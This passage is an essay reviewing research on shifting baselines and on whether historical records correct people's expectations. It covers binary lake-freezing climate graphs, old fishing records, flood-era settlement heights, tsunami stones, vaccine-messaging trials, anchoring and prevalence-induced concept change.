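People who look at a record draw different conclusions depending on its form. In *Informing the Boiling Frog*, an account of their own project, Grace Liu and her colleagues describe how an essay on shifting baselines helped prompt their work. So did Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, which had not frozen over for several years in a row. Liu, then an undergraduate, talked to long-term residents and searched the town's newspaper archives, where she found a steep decline in skating over the past century. People in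 Princeton could tell whether they had been able to skate, even though nobody could feel the average winter warming by a degree or two.

Liu, Snell and colleagues tested this observation experimentally in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*. They recruited 799 Americans online and told them about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. They then randomly assigned each participant to see one of two kinds of graph. One kind showed the average winter temperature for each year from 1939 to 2019. The other showed whether the lake had frozen completely in each of those years. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs so that both graphs in a pair had an equally strong trend over time.

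Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town, from 1 to 10. Among the 766 people who remained after exclusions for inattention, those who saw the freezing record gave an average rating of 7.5, and those who saw temperatures gave 6.6. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports the difference as d = 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.54.

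Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. Here the averages are 0.9 apart and the standard deviation is about 2.25, so d is 0.40. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the freezing group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The form of the graph made a real but moderate difference, and many people who saw temperatures were more alarmed than many who saw ice.

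Participants who saw the freezing record even rated the change in temperature higher than those who saw the temperatures themselves (7.3 against 6.6). The difference in perceived impact also appeared when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures, so it didn't arise just because people had failed to spot the warming. It appeared again with records from five real lakes, where the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7. However, Liu and colleagues had picked those five because their loss of ice was the clearest, and many lakes would make a less striking graph.

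### Why a steady change looks sudden

Liu and colleagues think the freezing record looks more alarming partly because people see a sudden break in it. In a second experiment, they asked 398 people whether they could see a point where the pattern changed. The researchers had built every series with a constant rate of change, so there was no such point, but 73% of those who saw the freezing record reported one, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The freezing-record group also agreed more closely on the year.

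The explanation the researchers offer is statistical. Imagine someone who assumes that the record contains a break and wants to know when it happened. For each year i, they can apply Bayes' rule:

P(break at i | data) ∝ P(data | break at i) × P(break at i)

The last term is how likely a break in that year seemed beforehand, and Liu and colleagues treat every year as equally likely. The result therefore depends only on the middle term, which is how well the data fit a break in year i. For the lake, a break is a change from one fixed chance of freezing to another. For temperatures, it is a change in the average, with the same amount of random variation before and after.

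Suppose the lake's chance of freezing falls steadily over ten winters, from 95% to 5%. One ordinary result would be that it freezes in the first three winters, fails to freeze in the fourth, freezes in the fifth and sixth, and never freezes again. If we split this record after the sixth winter, the lake froze in five of the six winters before the split and in none of the four after it. Using the best-fitting chance of freezing on each side, the probability of the whole sequence is about 0.067. The next-best split, after the third winter, gives about 0.015. A break after the sixth winter therefore fits more than four times as well as a break at any other point, even though the decline was steady.

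A single year rarely stands out so clearly in temperature data. Winters vary by several degrees, so a slightly warmer decade can fit within the model's range of ordinary variation. When the researchers set the model's variation much lower than the real variation, the results showed sharper breaks in the temperatures as well.

This model explains why a break in the freezing record would seem to have an obvious date, but it explains less well why people believe in a break at all. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the model only compares possible years for a break and does not include a steady decline as an alternative. The participants had also just answered a question about whether there was a break, which may have suggested the idea to them.

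The link between seeing a break and worrying more is only a correlation. Participants who reported a break gave an average impact rating of 7.65, compared with 6.7 for the others, but people who found the trend striking might well both report a break and give a high rating. Emotion probably plays some part, since it is easier to mind the loss of skating than a rise in average temperature. To test this, the researchers relabelled the same points as winters above or below 29°F. The labels made some difference when the trend was unclear, but impact ratings were about the same under either label when the trend was clear.

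### Whether an illusion can correct anyone

If correcting a shifted baseline means giving people a more accurate belief about the past, the freezing record had mixed results. People who saw it were more likely to believe in a sudden change that never happened. This resembles a memory illusion, except that the mistake comes from a graph. They may still have understood the overall amount of change better, but this can't be checked because the town was imaginary, so there is no correct rating from 1 to 10 for how much climate change has affected it.

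Liu and colleagues stress that the trends they compare are equivalent and that they don't select data to make a point. This seems fair, because whether a lake freezes is a fact, and it matters more to a skater than the average temperature does. But a record of freezing also separates good winters from bad ones, which a temperature graph doesn't do. People who need a standard may find it easier to get one from "the lake should freeze" than from a figure in degrees.

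But a mistaken belief in a break could do harm later. Someone who thinks the lake stopped freezing in about 1975 may look for something that happened that year, such as the opening of a new power station. They may also think the change is over. Steady warming gives more reason to act than a sudden change that ended 50 years ago, because it is still going on. So the freezing record could raise concern about the past but falsely reassure people about the future. Liu and colleagues didn't ask participants what they expected to happen next.

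More basically, the experiment can't show whether either record is better than none, because both groups saw 80 years of data. The temperature group's average of 6.6 might reflect the graph they saw or what they already thought about climate change. The task took about two minutes, and nobody had to do anything about the lake afterwards. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people normally experience climate change gradually, over years, and they leave it to future work to test whether binary records slow how quickly people get used to it.

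### Newspapers, photographs and virtual reefs

Researchers who reconstruct past ocean conditions often say that their work can change public expectations, but they have little evidence of it. In *The potential of historical ecology to aid understanding of human–ocean interactions*, Thurstan (2022) acknowledges that nobody has quantified how far knowledge of the past has changed society's idea of a healthy sea. She is somewhat encouraged by how often the popular media now mention shifting baselines, but adds that it is unknown how many people in fishing, recreation or marine policy have heard of the idea, or whether it affects their decisions. Someone can also know the term without knowing what their local bay used to contain.

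Local newspapers are one promising source because they describe the past in terms that ordinary anglers understand. For *Popular media records reveal multi-decadal trends in recreational fishing catch rates*, Thurstan, Game and Pandolfi (2017) collected 852 records of recreational fishing in and around the Noosa Estuary in Australia. Anglers caught an average of 32.5 fish per person on trips reported before 1960, and 18.8 on trips reported after that. The researchers hoped such figures would engage the public, but they did not test how readers responded.

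Their results suggest that readers would respond in different ways. Fishing competition winners caught about 31 fish each throughout the period, with no significant decline, so a champion who read that catches had collapsed could truthfully say that his own had not. Newspapers also seem to have preferred to report good days. Government inspectors found anglers catching 2.3 fish an hour in 1962 and 1963, while the trips in newspapers averaged 13 an hour before 1960 and 5.9 after. An angler who took 13 an hour as the old normal would have overcorrected his baseline.

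The Key West photographs have a similar bias, since only the biggest fish of the day went up on the board. McClenachan could allow for this by comparing those fish with the biggest fish of 2007, but a visitor who sees one old photograph on a museum wall cannot make that comparison. Psychological experiments also found that people more readily believed pleasant claims about the past when they saw a related photograph, even one that gave no evidence for the claim, apparently because the picture made the claim easier to imagine. A museum would therefore need to check what its visitors had learned as well as how strongly they felt.

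Soga and Gaston have some hope for virtual reality, because an immersive experience is closer to seeing the real thing. A person could swim through the reef off Key West as it was before the groupers disappeared. But the designers would have to decide how many groupers to include, and for many places the records are too thin to settle that. If they guessed, people might believe the guess in a convincing virtual reef more firmly than they would believe a fact shown in a real photograph.

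A fair test of either medium would compare it with recent images as well as with no images, because people who spend ten minutes looking at pictures of a reef may come to care about it whatever the date of the pictures. Similarly, respondents in the Trossachs who saw old maps spent longer thinking about woodland than those who saw only the present map, and the extra time alone may have made some of them want to do something about it.

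Soga and Gaston's phrase "limited and short lived" draws on a study of children, Otto and Pensini's *Nature-based environmental education of children* (2017). In that study, the children's sense of connection to nature accounted for 69% of the variation in their environmentally friendly behaviour, while their environmental knowledge accounted for only 2%. This gives reason to doubt that facts alone will change what people do, although the study's design can't establish that either knowledge or connectedness causes behaviour. The correlation gives some support to the claim that the effect is limited, but it isn't evidence that the effect is short lived.

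How long an effect lasts remains the largest gap in the evidence. Hanley and colleagues interviewed people once, McClenachan and colleagues surveyed them once, and Liu and colleagues tested them in a single sitting. The granddaughter's change of heart could have worn off by the following week without any of these designs detecting it. None of the three studies asked what conditions people considered normal or what was the worst they would accept, which leaves the middle of the chain from record to action almost empty:

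| Study | What people saw | Belief about the past | Sense of normal | Standard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanley and colleagues, Trossachs | Old maps or none | No measure | No measure | No direct measure, but the maps changed preferences for the woods | No detectable effect on hypothetical payments |
| Hanley and colleagues, Lake District | Old travel writing or none | No measure | No measure | No direct measure, and no significant effect on preferences | No detectable effect on hypothetical payments |
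| McClenachan and colleagues | No record | Respondents' own impressions of the last ten years | No measure | No measure | Higher hypothetical payments from those who perceived decline, a correlation only |
| Liu and colleagues | One of two records | The change seemed larger, and more often sudden, in the freezing record | No measure | No measure | No measure |

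## Reminders of past floods, tsunamis and diseases

People who warn the public about floods, tsunamis and infectious diseases face much the same problem as Pauly's fisheries scientists, except that here the past was worse than the present. Someone who has never seen a river flood may think a dry meadow beside it is a safe place for a house. Floods allow a longer test than the experiments with old maps and frozen lakes, because people leave evidence of where they chose to build.

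### Villages above the Vltava

In *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?* (2019), Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka examined where people in what is now the Czech Republic founded towns and villages before and after seven great floods on the river Vltava between 1118 and 1845. They looked for floods of more than 4,000 cubic metres of water a second in Prague, where the river normally carries about 145.

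To measure a settlement's height, the researchers took the elevation of the middle of its historic centre and subtracted the elevation of the nearest point on any watercourse. A village centre at 312 metres near a stream at 300 metres would have a height of 12 metres. They then compared settlements founded in the 25 years before each flood with those founded 0–25 and 25–50 years after it. The comparison covered 1,293 settlements.

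In the first 25 years after a flood, people founded settlements higher above the water than before. In the next 25 years, they founded them at about the old height again, and the researchers found no further trend in the third and fourth generations. They conclude that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses and fades within two generations. If so, generational amnesia can set in within about 50 years, even after a catastrophe.

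Fanta and colleagues say that people preferred higher ground for about 25 years, but that is also the length of the periods they compared. Suppose people usually build 10 metres above the river, but build at 16 metres for the first ten years after a flood. If they start new villages at a steady rate, the average height over the first 25 years is 12.4 metres, the same as if they had built at 12.4 metres throughout. The caution could therefore have worn off well before 25 years had passed.

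The study also lacks a proper control. The researchers compared the Vltava basin with the rest of the Czech Republic, but new settlements there moved uphill even more after the floods. They suggest this is because many of the floods also hit large parts of the comparison area. This is plausible, but it leaves them without a region that the floods missed, so their argument has to rely on timing. Most of the settlements date from the 17th to 19th centuries, so the last three floods probably account for much of the result.

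A second measure gave a weaker result. For 252 settlements, the researchers could check whether the site lay in the area that a 100-year flood (one with a 1% chance of happening in any year) would cover. Overall, the share of new settlements in these zones did not differ significantly before and after floods. Over the centuries, the share rose in the periods before floods but stayed roughly level in the periods after them, which suggests that settlers were somewhat cautious after a flood. Even so, in the 17th to 19th centuries, about 10% to 15% of the settlements founded just after a major flood were in flood zones.

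The Czech data show what people did but do not measure what they remembered, and forgetting is one of several possible reasons for their behavior. The founders of a village may have known about the last flood and built by the river anyway, because they needed water every day and a great flood came once in several generations. Fanta and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. McClenachan's data on Key West anglers have the same limitation.

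Fanta and colleagues claim that floods recorded in chronicles did not affect what ordinary people did, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use archives. But they did not compare communities that had a written record with communities that had none, and villagers who never saw a chronicle could hardly have learned from it. They point out that planners began to record and pass on detailed flood data systematically only in the 20th century. Earlier settlers may have understood that they should build higher without knowing how high.

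If people forget this quickly, medieval chronicles can be hard to interpret. When the Rhine flooded in 1343, a Strasbourg chronicler wrote that nobody alive remembered the river being so high or had heard of it. *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* infers from this that no comparable flood had happened for at least 100 years, or three generations. If Fanta and colleagues are right, the chronicler's words may show only that none had happened for about 50 years.

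High-water marks cut into walls might outlast spoken memories of a flood. Fanta and colleagues mention such marks as one way for a community to pass on its experience, but they did not test whether towns with marks built more safely. Residents walk past a mark and can compare its height with their own front door. Sellers who have to disclose past floods give buyers the same kind of information just before an expensive decision. To find out whether either works, researchers would need to track what people believed about the risk, what they paid for a house and whether they still had flood insurance ten years later, because someone could buy a policy after seeing a photograph of the street under water and drop it after a few dry years.

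### Stones that mark old tsunamis

In March 1933, a tsunami on the Sanriku coast of north-eastern Japan left 3,064 people dead or missing. Communities used leftover relief donations to put up stone monuments. The official map now lists 378 disaster monuments in north-eastern Japan's six prefectures, 276 of them about tsunamis, according to the presentation *東北の自然災害伝承碑* (Hashimoto, 2025).

The best-known stone is in Aneyoshi, a small community in the city of Miyako. 99% Invisible's *Tsunami Stones* translates part of its inscription as "Do not build any homes below this point". Residents obeyed, and their houses escaped the tsunami of March 2011. Smithsonian Magazine's *These Century-Old Stone "Tsunami Stones" Dot Japan's Coastline* reports that a 12-year-old from the village said afterwards that everyone knew about the markers and had studied them in school.

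Aneyoshi shows that a record can guide what people do long after the event. But it is a single village, and it became famous because the warning worked. *石に刻まれた明治29年・昭和8年の三陸沖地震津波* (Metoki 2013), a study of the stones in Iwate prefecture, compares Aneyoshi with the many places where the 2011 tsunami knocked over the stones or washed them away. The historian Itoko Kitahara told a reporter in 2011 that some places had heeded past lessons but many had not.

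To find out whether the stones saved lives in general, researchers have to compare places with and without them. Sato and Imamura (2020) noted in *Tsunami Disaster Tradition before the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake* that the effect of such traditions on casualties had not yet been quantified. Kashima, Sato and Imamura use a workable design in *東日本大震災における津波伝承知の減災効果*, relating the death rate in each flooded district of three prefectures to the district's tsunami stones and to place names that preserve the memory of earlier tsunamis.

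A raw difference in death rates between districts with and without monuments would be hard to interpret. Ushiyama, Honma and colleagues (2014), in *Relationship between Primary Causes and Rate of Victim*, used the addresses of 5,485 victims to calculate death rates for small squares of the Sanriku coast, and found that the rates were related to water depth. Communities tend to put up monuments where an earlier tsunami killed many people, and the next one may well be deep in the same places. Districts with monuments could therefore have more deaths even if every monument had saved someone. Monuments could also seem more protective than they are, because residents who look after them may be more likely to practise evacuations.

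Tsunami stones can't help people who don't know what they are, as Hirakawa, Sato and Imamura point out in *津波碑の存在認識に関する基礎研究*, a study of the city of Rikuzentakata, which had 24 stones from the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933. They sent photographs and a map of the stones to 1,560 households and asked which ones people had recognised as tsunami monuments before 2011. These households were in temporary and public housing for people who had lost their homes, so the survey could reach only survivors. If residents who knew the stones were more likely to survive, the survey would overstate how well known the stones had been.

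Some evidence suggests that communities can preserve the memory of a disaster in other ways. Sato's (2026) presentation on passing on the experience of the 2011 disaster, *東日本大震災の「震災伝承」の観点から*, describes a study of districts where nobody died that year. Two of them, Otanabe and Yagi, had lost 100 and 79 people in 1933 and had held memorial services for the victims. The services may have kept residents alert. But the researchers looked for what districts without deaths had in common, so their study doesn't show how many districts held services and still lost people. The shape of the bay or a good sea wall might also explain why everyone survived.

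Even a well-known stone can mislead people if it is no longer in its original place. Hashimoto describes one at Kugunarihama that first stood at the foot of the hills and is now on the shore, 450 metres away. Another, at Hadenya, first stood on the coast and ended up on high ground 300 metres away. Visitors would be wrong to take either stone's current position as a sign of how far the water came. Hashimoto suggests that each monument needs a "résumé", a record of where it has stood.

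An accurate mark shows how far one tsunami came, but the next may go further. Sato's presentation lists five reasons why people were slow to evacuate in 2011, including that earlier experience had not been passed on to them well enough and that the tsunami exceeded the hazard maps' predictions. Residents who treat an old high-water line as the worst case could make the same mistake as those who trusted the maps. The reef managers whom Jackson criticised made a similar mistake.

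### Pictures of diseases that have become rare

Vaccination has made measles, mumps and rubella so uncommon in rich countries that many parents have never seen a case. Health agencies sometimes show these parents pictures and stories of sick children, hoping to make the diseases seem more frightening than the vaccine.

In *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014) tested four messages about measles, mumps and rubella on a nationally representative sample of 1,759 American parents in June and July 2011. They randomly assigned each parent to one of five groups. One group saw pictures of children with the diseases, another read a mother's account of her baby's hospital stay with measles, and a third read a plain description of the diseases and their dangers. A fourth read evidence that the combined vaccine (MMR) does not cause autism, and the control group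 read about feeding birds. All the parents then said how likely they would be to give MMR to a future child.

None of the messages made parents more likely to say they would vaccinate, and some increased concern about vaccine safety. Among parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, Nyhan and colleagues estimate that the pictures raised the proportion who strongly agreed that some vaccines cause autism from 8.9% to 12.6%. The mother's story raised the proportion who thought serious side effects very likely from 7.7% to 13.8%. The researchers suggest that the pictures and the story made parents think about danger in general, including danger from the vaccine.

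The evidence that the pictures backfired is weaker than the evidence about the story. The pictures multiplied the odds of a parent agreeing more strongly by 1.47, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.02 to 2.13, where 1 means no effect. With four messages and three outcomes to test, one result this borderline could easily arise by chance. Parents' intention to vaccinate also had limited room to improve, because even in the least favourable group about 70% of those who read about birds were very likely to vaccinate.

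A year later, Horne, Powell and colleagues (2015), in *Countering antivaccination attitudes*, got a better result with similar material. They recruited adults online and measured their attitudes to vaccines with five questions. The next day, participants read about the dangers of the diseases, the evidence against a link between vaccines and autism, or an unrelated topic, then answered the same questions again. The disease group read a mother's account, saw three pictures of sick children and read three short warnings. Fewer than half of the 315 people in the final sample were parents.

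Attitudes improved more in the disease group than in the control group (d = 0.41). This difference is close to the effect of the frozen lake on how people rated climate change. On the six-point attitude scale it was small, probably between 0.06 and 0.29 of a point. The third of participants with the least favourable initial attitudes improved most. The evidence about autism had no detectable effect on attitudes.

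The two trials conflict less than they appear to. Horne and colleagues gave people the story, the pictures and the warnings together, whereas Nyhan and colleagues tested the pictures and the story separately. They also measured different outcomes. Horne and colleagues averaged answers about vaccines in general, and a person can come to think slightly better of vaccines without changing their plans for a future child. Neither trial followed people beyond the session in which they saw the material.

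Betsch, Korn and Holtmann (2015) re-analysed Horne and colleagues' data in *Don't try to convert the antivaccinators, instead target the fence-sitters* and attributed the improvement to people who were undecided. This seems likely, because the average score before the trial was already 4.86 out of 6, so the least favourable third must have included many people with only mild doubts. Old fishing records might similarly have more effect on visitors who have never thought about the bay than on anglers who are sure it was always like this.

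Two later studies checked whether the effects of pictures lasted for a week. In *Misinformation lingers in memory*, Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala (2017) tried pictures of sick children and two other approaches on 120 students in Edinburgh and Italy. They reported that the messages were ineffective and often strengthened false beliefs, but each of the four groups had only about 30 students. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023) repeated the study with 380 UK adults, the same pictures and more reliable questions. People who saw the pictures did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about side effects or autism, or in their reluctance to vaccinate, either straight afterwards or a week later.

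Ecker and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed small effects. Still, their study is the larger and better measured of the two, and it provides no evidence that pictures backfire and little evidence that they help. Based on the four trials, a single look at a picture of a sick child probably changes most people's views very little.

Ecker and colleagues' results also show why museums should be careful about judging an exhibition by asking visitors the same questions before and after their visit. About 56% of the people who saw pictures of sick children were less worried about vaccines afterwards, but so were 54% of the control group, who had read tips on avoiding medical errors. Without the control group, the pictures would have looked fairly successful.

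All these trials relied on what people said. In *Evaluating the Effects of Vaccine Messaging on Immunization Intentions and Behavior*, Clayton, Flynn and colleagues (2021) also checked Vermont's vaccination records several months after sending parents messages. One trial included 678 parents with at least some hesitancy about vaccines, and the other recruited parents whose young children were overdue for them. Some parents read that most Vermont families vaccinate, and others read corrections of common myths. Neither message measurably changed parents' attitudes or intentions, or whether their children got the vaccines. The researchers did not test pictures of disease, so the trials don't settle whether those would change behaviour. They do show that researchers can measure whether messages lead to action when someone keeps a register of what people did.

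### What the successful reminders had in common

Aneyoshi had several advantages. The stone was in the village, its inscription named a line that residents could see, and children learned about it at school. We can't tell from one village which mattered most, but evidence from elsewhere gives some indication.

Local knowledge of past floods is probably not enough to keep people from building near a river. Fanta and colleagues studied local floods that people had seen for themselves, but new settlements later returned to the river. Local knowledge may still be necessary, because a builder can't learn from a general warning about rivers which meadow will flood.

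Reminders seem to have more effect when they include a specific request. Clayton and colleagues cite an experiment in which Louisiana's health department sent older people postcards reminding them to get vaccinated against flu, tetanus, shingles and pneumonia. Vaccination rates rose slightly. Recipients did not have to work out what to do, as they would from a picture of a disease. But the Vermont messages also included instructions for finding a provider, and they had no measurable effect. Clear instructions may help people who have merely put off a vaccination more than people who have doubts about it.

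The case for repeating reminders is plausible but largely untested. Fanta and colleagues think that people need to hear about a disaster at least once in each generation. A memorial service meets that need better than a roadside stone because it lets older residents explain to younger ones what happened. The week-long vaccine studies did not test repetition, since participants saw the material only once before researchers checked whether its effect had lasted.

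A rule can change the behavior of people whom reminders haven't convinced, though some will look for a way around it. In 2015 Vermont stopped parents from refusing school vaccinations on philosophical grounds. In the school year before the change, 6.1% of kindergartners had exemptions. The share with religious exemptions grew from 0.5% in 2011–2012 to 3.5% in 2019–2020. Some families seem to have kept refusing and changed only their stated reason. Others may have vaccinated their children, since 3.5% is well below 6.1%, although the two figures don't cover the same kinds of exemption. Laws that set a past state of nature as their target also try to make historical records affect decisions, whether or not people remember that past.

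Disaster reminders have two advantages over records of decline. First, people can protect themselves without waiting for anyone else. A family in Aneyoshi could build above the stone whatever the next village did, but the granddaughter with the logbooks can't restore the bay by fishing less on her own. Second, nobody needs persuading that a flood is bad, whereas people who learn that a bay once yielded 100 fish a day may think the old catch was wonderful and still see no reason to expect it back.

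Everyday experience can confirm records of decline, which gives them one advantage over flood warnings. An angler who knows about the old catches gets some confirmation each time he comes home with a poor one, but only as long as he still compares his catch with the old figure. People who heed a flood warning give something up to avoid a danger that may not come in their lifetime, and every dry year makes the sacrifice look more pointless.

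Unlike a photograph of large fish, the Aneyoshi inscription also gave a limit and specified which side of it to build on, so even a resident who knew nothing about tsunamis could follow it. The granddaughter's logbooks don't specify the catch at which the fishery should close, so she and her neighbours would have to agree on a figure and write it down while they still remembered why it mattered.

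## Anchoring and drifting standards in judgement experiments

Even if the granddaughter and her neighbours write down a figure for closing the fishery, it may not keep affecting how they judge their catches. Judgement experiments give some reason to think it would, because people's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just considered. But people also adjust their categories to fit what they have seen lately, which could undo the record's effect.

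### How a number pulls an estimate

In a 1974 article, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of people. They asked these people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who got 10 and 45% among those who got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect, which psychologists call anchoring.

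Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. Someone who finds anything from 25% to 45% plausible would stop at 25% when adjusting up from 10%, and at 45% when adjusting down from 65%. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) adds that people avoid extreme judgements when they are unsure, which may discourage them from moving far from the anchor. However, *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* found no evidence that people adjust in only one direction, as the original explanation implies.

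Another theory, scale distortion, is that the anchor changes how large other numbers feel. A person might normally think 1,000 pounds is a reasonable weight for a giraffe. After considering 15 pounds, they may find 1,000 too large and give a lower figure, although they picture the same giraffe. If the theory is right, archives may change people's estimates without correcting their expectations. A visitor who has just read about catches of 100 fish might give a higher figure for a normal catch without expecting any more fish.

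Anchoring is well established. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, reports an average effect of g = 0.825, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.765 to 0.884. Hedges' g is nearly the same measure as Cohen's d, so this is about twice the effect of the frozen lake on how people rated climate change. If estimates follow a bell curve, a random person shown a high anchor would give a higher estimate than a random person shown a low one about 72% of the time. The effect remained large after corrections for extensive publication bias, but it varied greatly between studies. In experiments on what people would pay for something, the effect has been moderate and smaller than early studies suggested.

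An anchor generally affects people's judgement only if they compare it with the thing they are judging. In 2008 Critcher and Gilovich reported that people expected to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* argues that such effects of unrelated numbers don't hold up, and a meta-analysis by David Shanks and colleagues came to the same conclusion. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found that they were reduced or absent. An old catch figure on a museum wall may therefore have no effect on a visitor who walks past it. It would probably have more effect if she were asked whether a normal catch today is higher or lower.

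A catch figure from the same bay is relevant, which makes its effect harder to interpret. The number on the wheel had no bearing on the United Nations, so any influence it had on people's estimates was a mistake. A logbook is evidence of what the bay can produce, and the granddaughter would be foolish to ignore it. To separate anchoring from learning, researchers could show some people a real logbook and others the same figures with a warning that somebody made them up. If both groups changed their estimates equally, the record would be working only as an anchor, and a false record would shift expectations as much as a real one.

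In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that the usual measures of how strongly a person responds to anchors are mostly unreliable. A museum could not use them to identify the visitors for whom an old figure would make the most difference.

### Anchoring, contrast and separate categories

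A past value can also make the present look worse by comparison, which psychologists call a contrast effect, or have no effect because people think it belongs to another category. Suppose the granddaughter has to guess the average daily catch in the next bay, which she has never fished. Without the logbooks she would guess 25 fish. After reading that her own bay once yielded 100 a day, she guesses 40. This is anchoring, because the old figure pulled her estimate towards it.

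A fisher might rate her catch of 20 fish 6 out of 10 before seeing the old logbooks and 3 out of 10 afterwards. This is contrast, because she knew both times that she had caught 20 fish and changed only her opinion of the catch.

But suppose the logbook came from a commercial trawler that landed 5,000 fish a day. She decides that trawling is irrelevant to fishing from a small boat, so she still guesses 25 for the next bay and still rates her own catch 6. She is right to set the record aside. People can also deliberately dismiss the whole past in this way, on the grounds that conditions were different.

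Anchoring and contrast can occur together, and scale distortion theory uses contrast to explain anchoring, but they affect different parts of a correction. An anchor may change what the granddaughter says is normal, while contrast may make her less satisfied with what she has. Neither necessarily changes the catch level at which she would close the fishery.

### When blue dots become rare

In the usual anchoring experiment, people give their estimate right after seeing the anchor, so it can't show whether a past value keeps affecting them as conditions change. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested how stable people's categories remain over a longer series of judgements. They showed students 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, one at a time for half a second each, and asked whether each was blue.

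For one group, 50% of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other, that share fell in steps after the first 200 dots, from 50% to 40%, 28%, 16% and finally 6%. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group barely changed its answers. The experiment had only 21 participants, but the researchers found the same drift in larger groups.

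Further experiments tested whether people could resist the drift. In one, participants drifted even though the researchers had told them that blue dots would become less common. In another, the researchers asked some participants to give the same answer if they saw the same dot again. They asked others to do the same and also offered a $10 bonus to the five most consistent. Participants who were only asked to be consistent drifted more than those who were told nothing, for no obvious reason. Those who could win the bonus drifted about 30% less, judging by the coefficients in the researchers' model, but their drift was still clear. A small chance of winning $10 is a weak incentive, and a larger one might have reduced the drift further.

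The drift was also no smaller when the blue share fell from 50% to 6% all at once. Levari and colleagues' results suggest that people can adjust to a sudden change too, even when warned about it. A common explanation of shifting baseline syndrome, that the decline is too slow to notice, may still be true in many cases.

How people's standards shift depends on which category becomes rare. In the dots experiment, people widened their idea of blue as blue dots became scarce. If good catches become scarce, an angler might likewise start to call 50 fish a good day when she used to require 80, which looks like a lowered baseline. But when the bad category becomes scarce, people seem to become stricter. Levari and colleagues asked participants to review 240 study proposals as if they sat on a research ethics board. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous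 ones. Similarly, in an experiment with faces, people judged more of the ambiguous faces to be threats as threatening ones became rare.

Tolerating a decline is different from widening a category in either of these ways, because a society that tolerates decline sees more bad cases and stops objecting to some of them. In the closest experiment, Levari and colleagues increased the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, and people became less willing to call ambiguous dots blue. If bad fishing days work like blue dots, anglers would stop calling a mediocre day bad as bad days became common. But the researchers tested an increase only with colours, and the name people give to a day is not the same as their standard.

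### Whether old examples can stop the drift

One explanation for the drift is range–frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe it as a combination of two comparisons. People judge where something falls between the smallest and largest examples they have seen, and they also judge how it ranks among all the examples. A common way to write this is

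J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

where J is the judgement, R is the position within the range (from 0 to 1), F is the share of examples that are smaller, and w is the weight that people give to the range. Suppose an angler gives the range a weight of 0.7 and calls a day good when J is above 0.5. The table shows how she would judge a catch of 45 fish.

| Days she compares it with | R | F | J | Her verdict |
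|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches spread evenly from 0 to 100 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Not good |
| 94% of catches spread evenly from 0 to 50, the rest from 50 to 100 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.57 | Good |
| 94% of catches spread evenly from 0 to 50, the rest from 50 to 160 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.45 | Not good |

In the second row, large catches have become rare, so a catch of 45 fish is now better than most and the angler begins to call it good. In the third row, large catches are just as rare, but the best of them are much larger. This makes 45 look small again and cancels the effect of its higher rank.

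David Levari tested this idea in *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change* (2022). According to Albrecht and Spektor, he expanded the range of the category that was becoming rare so that ambiguous examples kept the same relative position, which reduced or eliminated the drift. Their summary omits how extreme the added examples were and how often they appeared. Devine, Germain and colleagues (2022) mention in *Changes in the Prevalence of Thin Bodies Bias Young Women's Judgments* that Levari also observed drift when people judged whether news stories were true.

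This is the closest laboratory test of keeping old examples in view, and it gives some hope that archives can correct shifted expectations. But it tested more than that. In the original experiment, participants' judgements drifted even though they kept seeing old examples, with about 39 of the last 650 dots still coming from the blue half of the range. According to range–frequency theory, added examples have to go beyond what people have already seen to counter the drift.

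A logbook could extend the range of catches that the granddaughter judges against, since she has never seen anyone catch 100 fish. It would do less for her grandmother, who already remembers catches that large. So if the theory is right, a record should prevent the most drift in latecomers. It should also prevent more drift if it exaggerates, because people should judge a given catch as smaller against a range that runs to 160 fish than against one that runs to 100. The Noosa newspapers that preferred to report good fishing days might then prevent more drift in anglers' judgements than the inspectors' more accurate counts.

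Another weakness of the comparison with archives is that people in these experiments saw the extreme examples mixed in with the ordinary ones and judged them all the same way. An angler sees her own catch every day but might look at the logbook only once a year, and she may not compare her catch with its entries.

*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports two experiments that replicated the drift. A rival theory about how people set their cut-offs predicted the drift's size and timing just as well as range–frequency theory did. The abstract also reports that colours looked more or less similar to people depending on the mixture they had seen, even when nobody asked them to sort the colours into categories. The drift may therefore affect more than people's choice of words.

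### Telling people when they are wrong

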